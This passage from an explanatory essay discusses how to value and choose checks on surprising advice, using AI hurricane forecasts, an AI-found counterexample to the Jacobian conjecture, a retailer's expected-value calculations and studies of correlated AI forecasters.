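As of September 6, 2026, the model was still ahead of the official forecasts and all other public models in predicting storms' paths that year, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). This record doesn't show that other AI models, or even other outputs of the same model, are reliable. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes a European AI model that was excellent at predicting paths in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting wind speed. A sensible limit would have been loose for its path forecasts and very tight for its wind forecasts.

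### Surprises that anyone can check

Nobody could verify Melissa's peak until it arrived, but some surprising claims can be checked immediately. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing belief in algebra, was about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first one.

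By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. One can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

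A mathematician who discounted claims by how surprising they are would have wrongly given this one almost no weight. A skeptic could instead test it by doing the algebra. Easy checking also makes overconfidence less harmful. The model that predicted it would resolve 62% of its chosen conjectures resolved only 10% and wasted a lot of computing, but because a computer checked its proofs, its failures were not accepted as theorems.

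A proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. Someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about, especially if the adviser wrote it.

The payoff formula can be used to calculate how much a check is worth. Suppose again that profit and loss are proportional to the order, and that a check always reveals whether the adviser is right. With the check, the retailer earns G with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its expected gain is qG. Without it, the expected gain is the larger of zero and qG − (1 − q)L. The retailer should pay at most the difference, which is the smaller of qG and (1 − q)L.

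In the example with q = 0.6, a check is worth $6,000. If the adviser were almost certainly wrong, with q at 1%, a check would still be worth $100, enough to pay for a phone call. If q were 99%, it would be worth $200. Checks are worth most when q is in the middle, where the retailer is least sure whether to act. Surprising advice from an adviser with a good record often falls there, and the stakes also tend to be higher because following it means a bigger change.

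### Comparing the ways to check

Few business forecasts come with a proof, but a retailer has other ways to escalate a recommendation. The table shows what each is worth in the same example, before subtracting the cost of the check, compared with zero for ignoring the advice.

| Check | In the purchasing example | Expected value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | None exists for next week's demand | – | Works only for claims that logic or calculation can settle |
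| Test | Call the customer who supposedly wants 300 units | $6,000 | There may be no such fact to test |
| Independent second opinion | Ask a forecaster who confirms 80% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones | $3,200 | The second forecaster may share the first one's mistakes |
| Delay | Wait for early sales, by which time half the extra profit is gone | $3,000 | The supplier may need the order today |
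| Small trial | Order 20 extra units this week | −$133 now, then $6,000 for each later week that high demand would last | Useless if the opportunity lasts only a week |

A proof can be the easiest check or the hardest, since a computer can verify a formal proof automatically, but experts may need months to find an error in a long informal one. For most purchases, a test is the best place to start because it takes a few minutes and directly checks the fact behind the forecast.

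The value of a second opinion depends heavily on how independent it is of the first. If the second forecaster repeated half of the first one's mistakes instead of a fifth, the second opinion's value would fall from $3,200 to $800. If it repeated 60% of them, the second opinion would be worth nothing. AI models are often too similar for this purpose. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts for 104 soccer matches and found an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over a typical model's.

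Consulting a model whose forecasts differ from the others' can therefore help more than consulting the next most accurate model. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination included xAI's Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy by itself. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two were nearly interchangeable.

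Two weaker models can replace a stronger one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 comparison groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest member. An average group had about 70 possible pairs, so some of those wins may be luck, but in every group the best pair came within 5% of the strongest member's Brier score.

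Hurricane forecasters have a better source of second opinions. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will change while AI models learn patterns from past weather, so the two make different types of errors. A retailer might get a similar second opinion from a salesperson who talks to customers.

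A delay is useful only if new evidence will arrive during it. Papin's six hours brought satellite images and a new model run.

A small trial is the only check in the table that earns money if the adviser is right. The 20 extra units bring in $667 if demand has jumped and lose $1,333 if it hasn't, so the trial costs $133 on average, a very good price for learning whether to order 300 extra units next week. A patient manipulator could still let the trial succeed.

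### When there is no time to check

Sometimes the supplier needs an answer within the hour and the retailer cannot reach anyone by phone. The retailer can look for a part of the advice that would cost little to follow even if the advice is wrong. For instance, paying $500 to reserve the 300 units would preserve most of the possible profit and limit the loss to that amount. Jamaica's early preparations were similar because they would have been useful even if Melissa had not strengthened beyond Category 4.

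If the retailer must follow the advice fully or not at all, it should follow it when q is greater than L/(G + L). In the example, the adviser must be right more than two-thirds of the time. For a disaster warning, the threshold can be far lower. If ignoring a true warning does 20 times as much harm as acting on a false one, acting is better at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Keeping to the baseline is not the cautious choice in that case. But someone other than the adviser has to estimate the harm, or the rule is open to Pascal's mugging.

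These thresholds need a believable value of q. Without one, the retailer should decide how much it can afford to lose and limit the order so that it can't lose more than that. If it can afford to lose $5,000 and losses are proportional to the number of extra units, it should order 75 extra units. If demand does reach 400, it will miss out on $7,500 of profit.

The retailer should estimate how much profit it missed by capping each order, because good advice that isn't followed is easy to overlook, as it was in the Kenyan clinics. It can raise the cap if the missed profits regularly exceed the losses the cap prevented.
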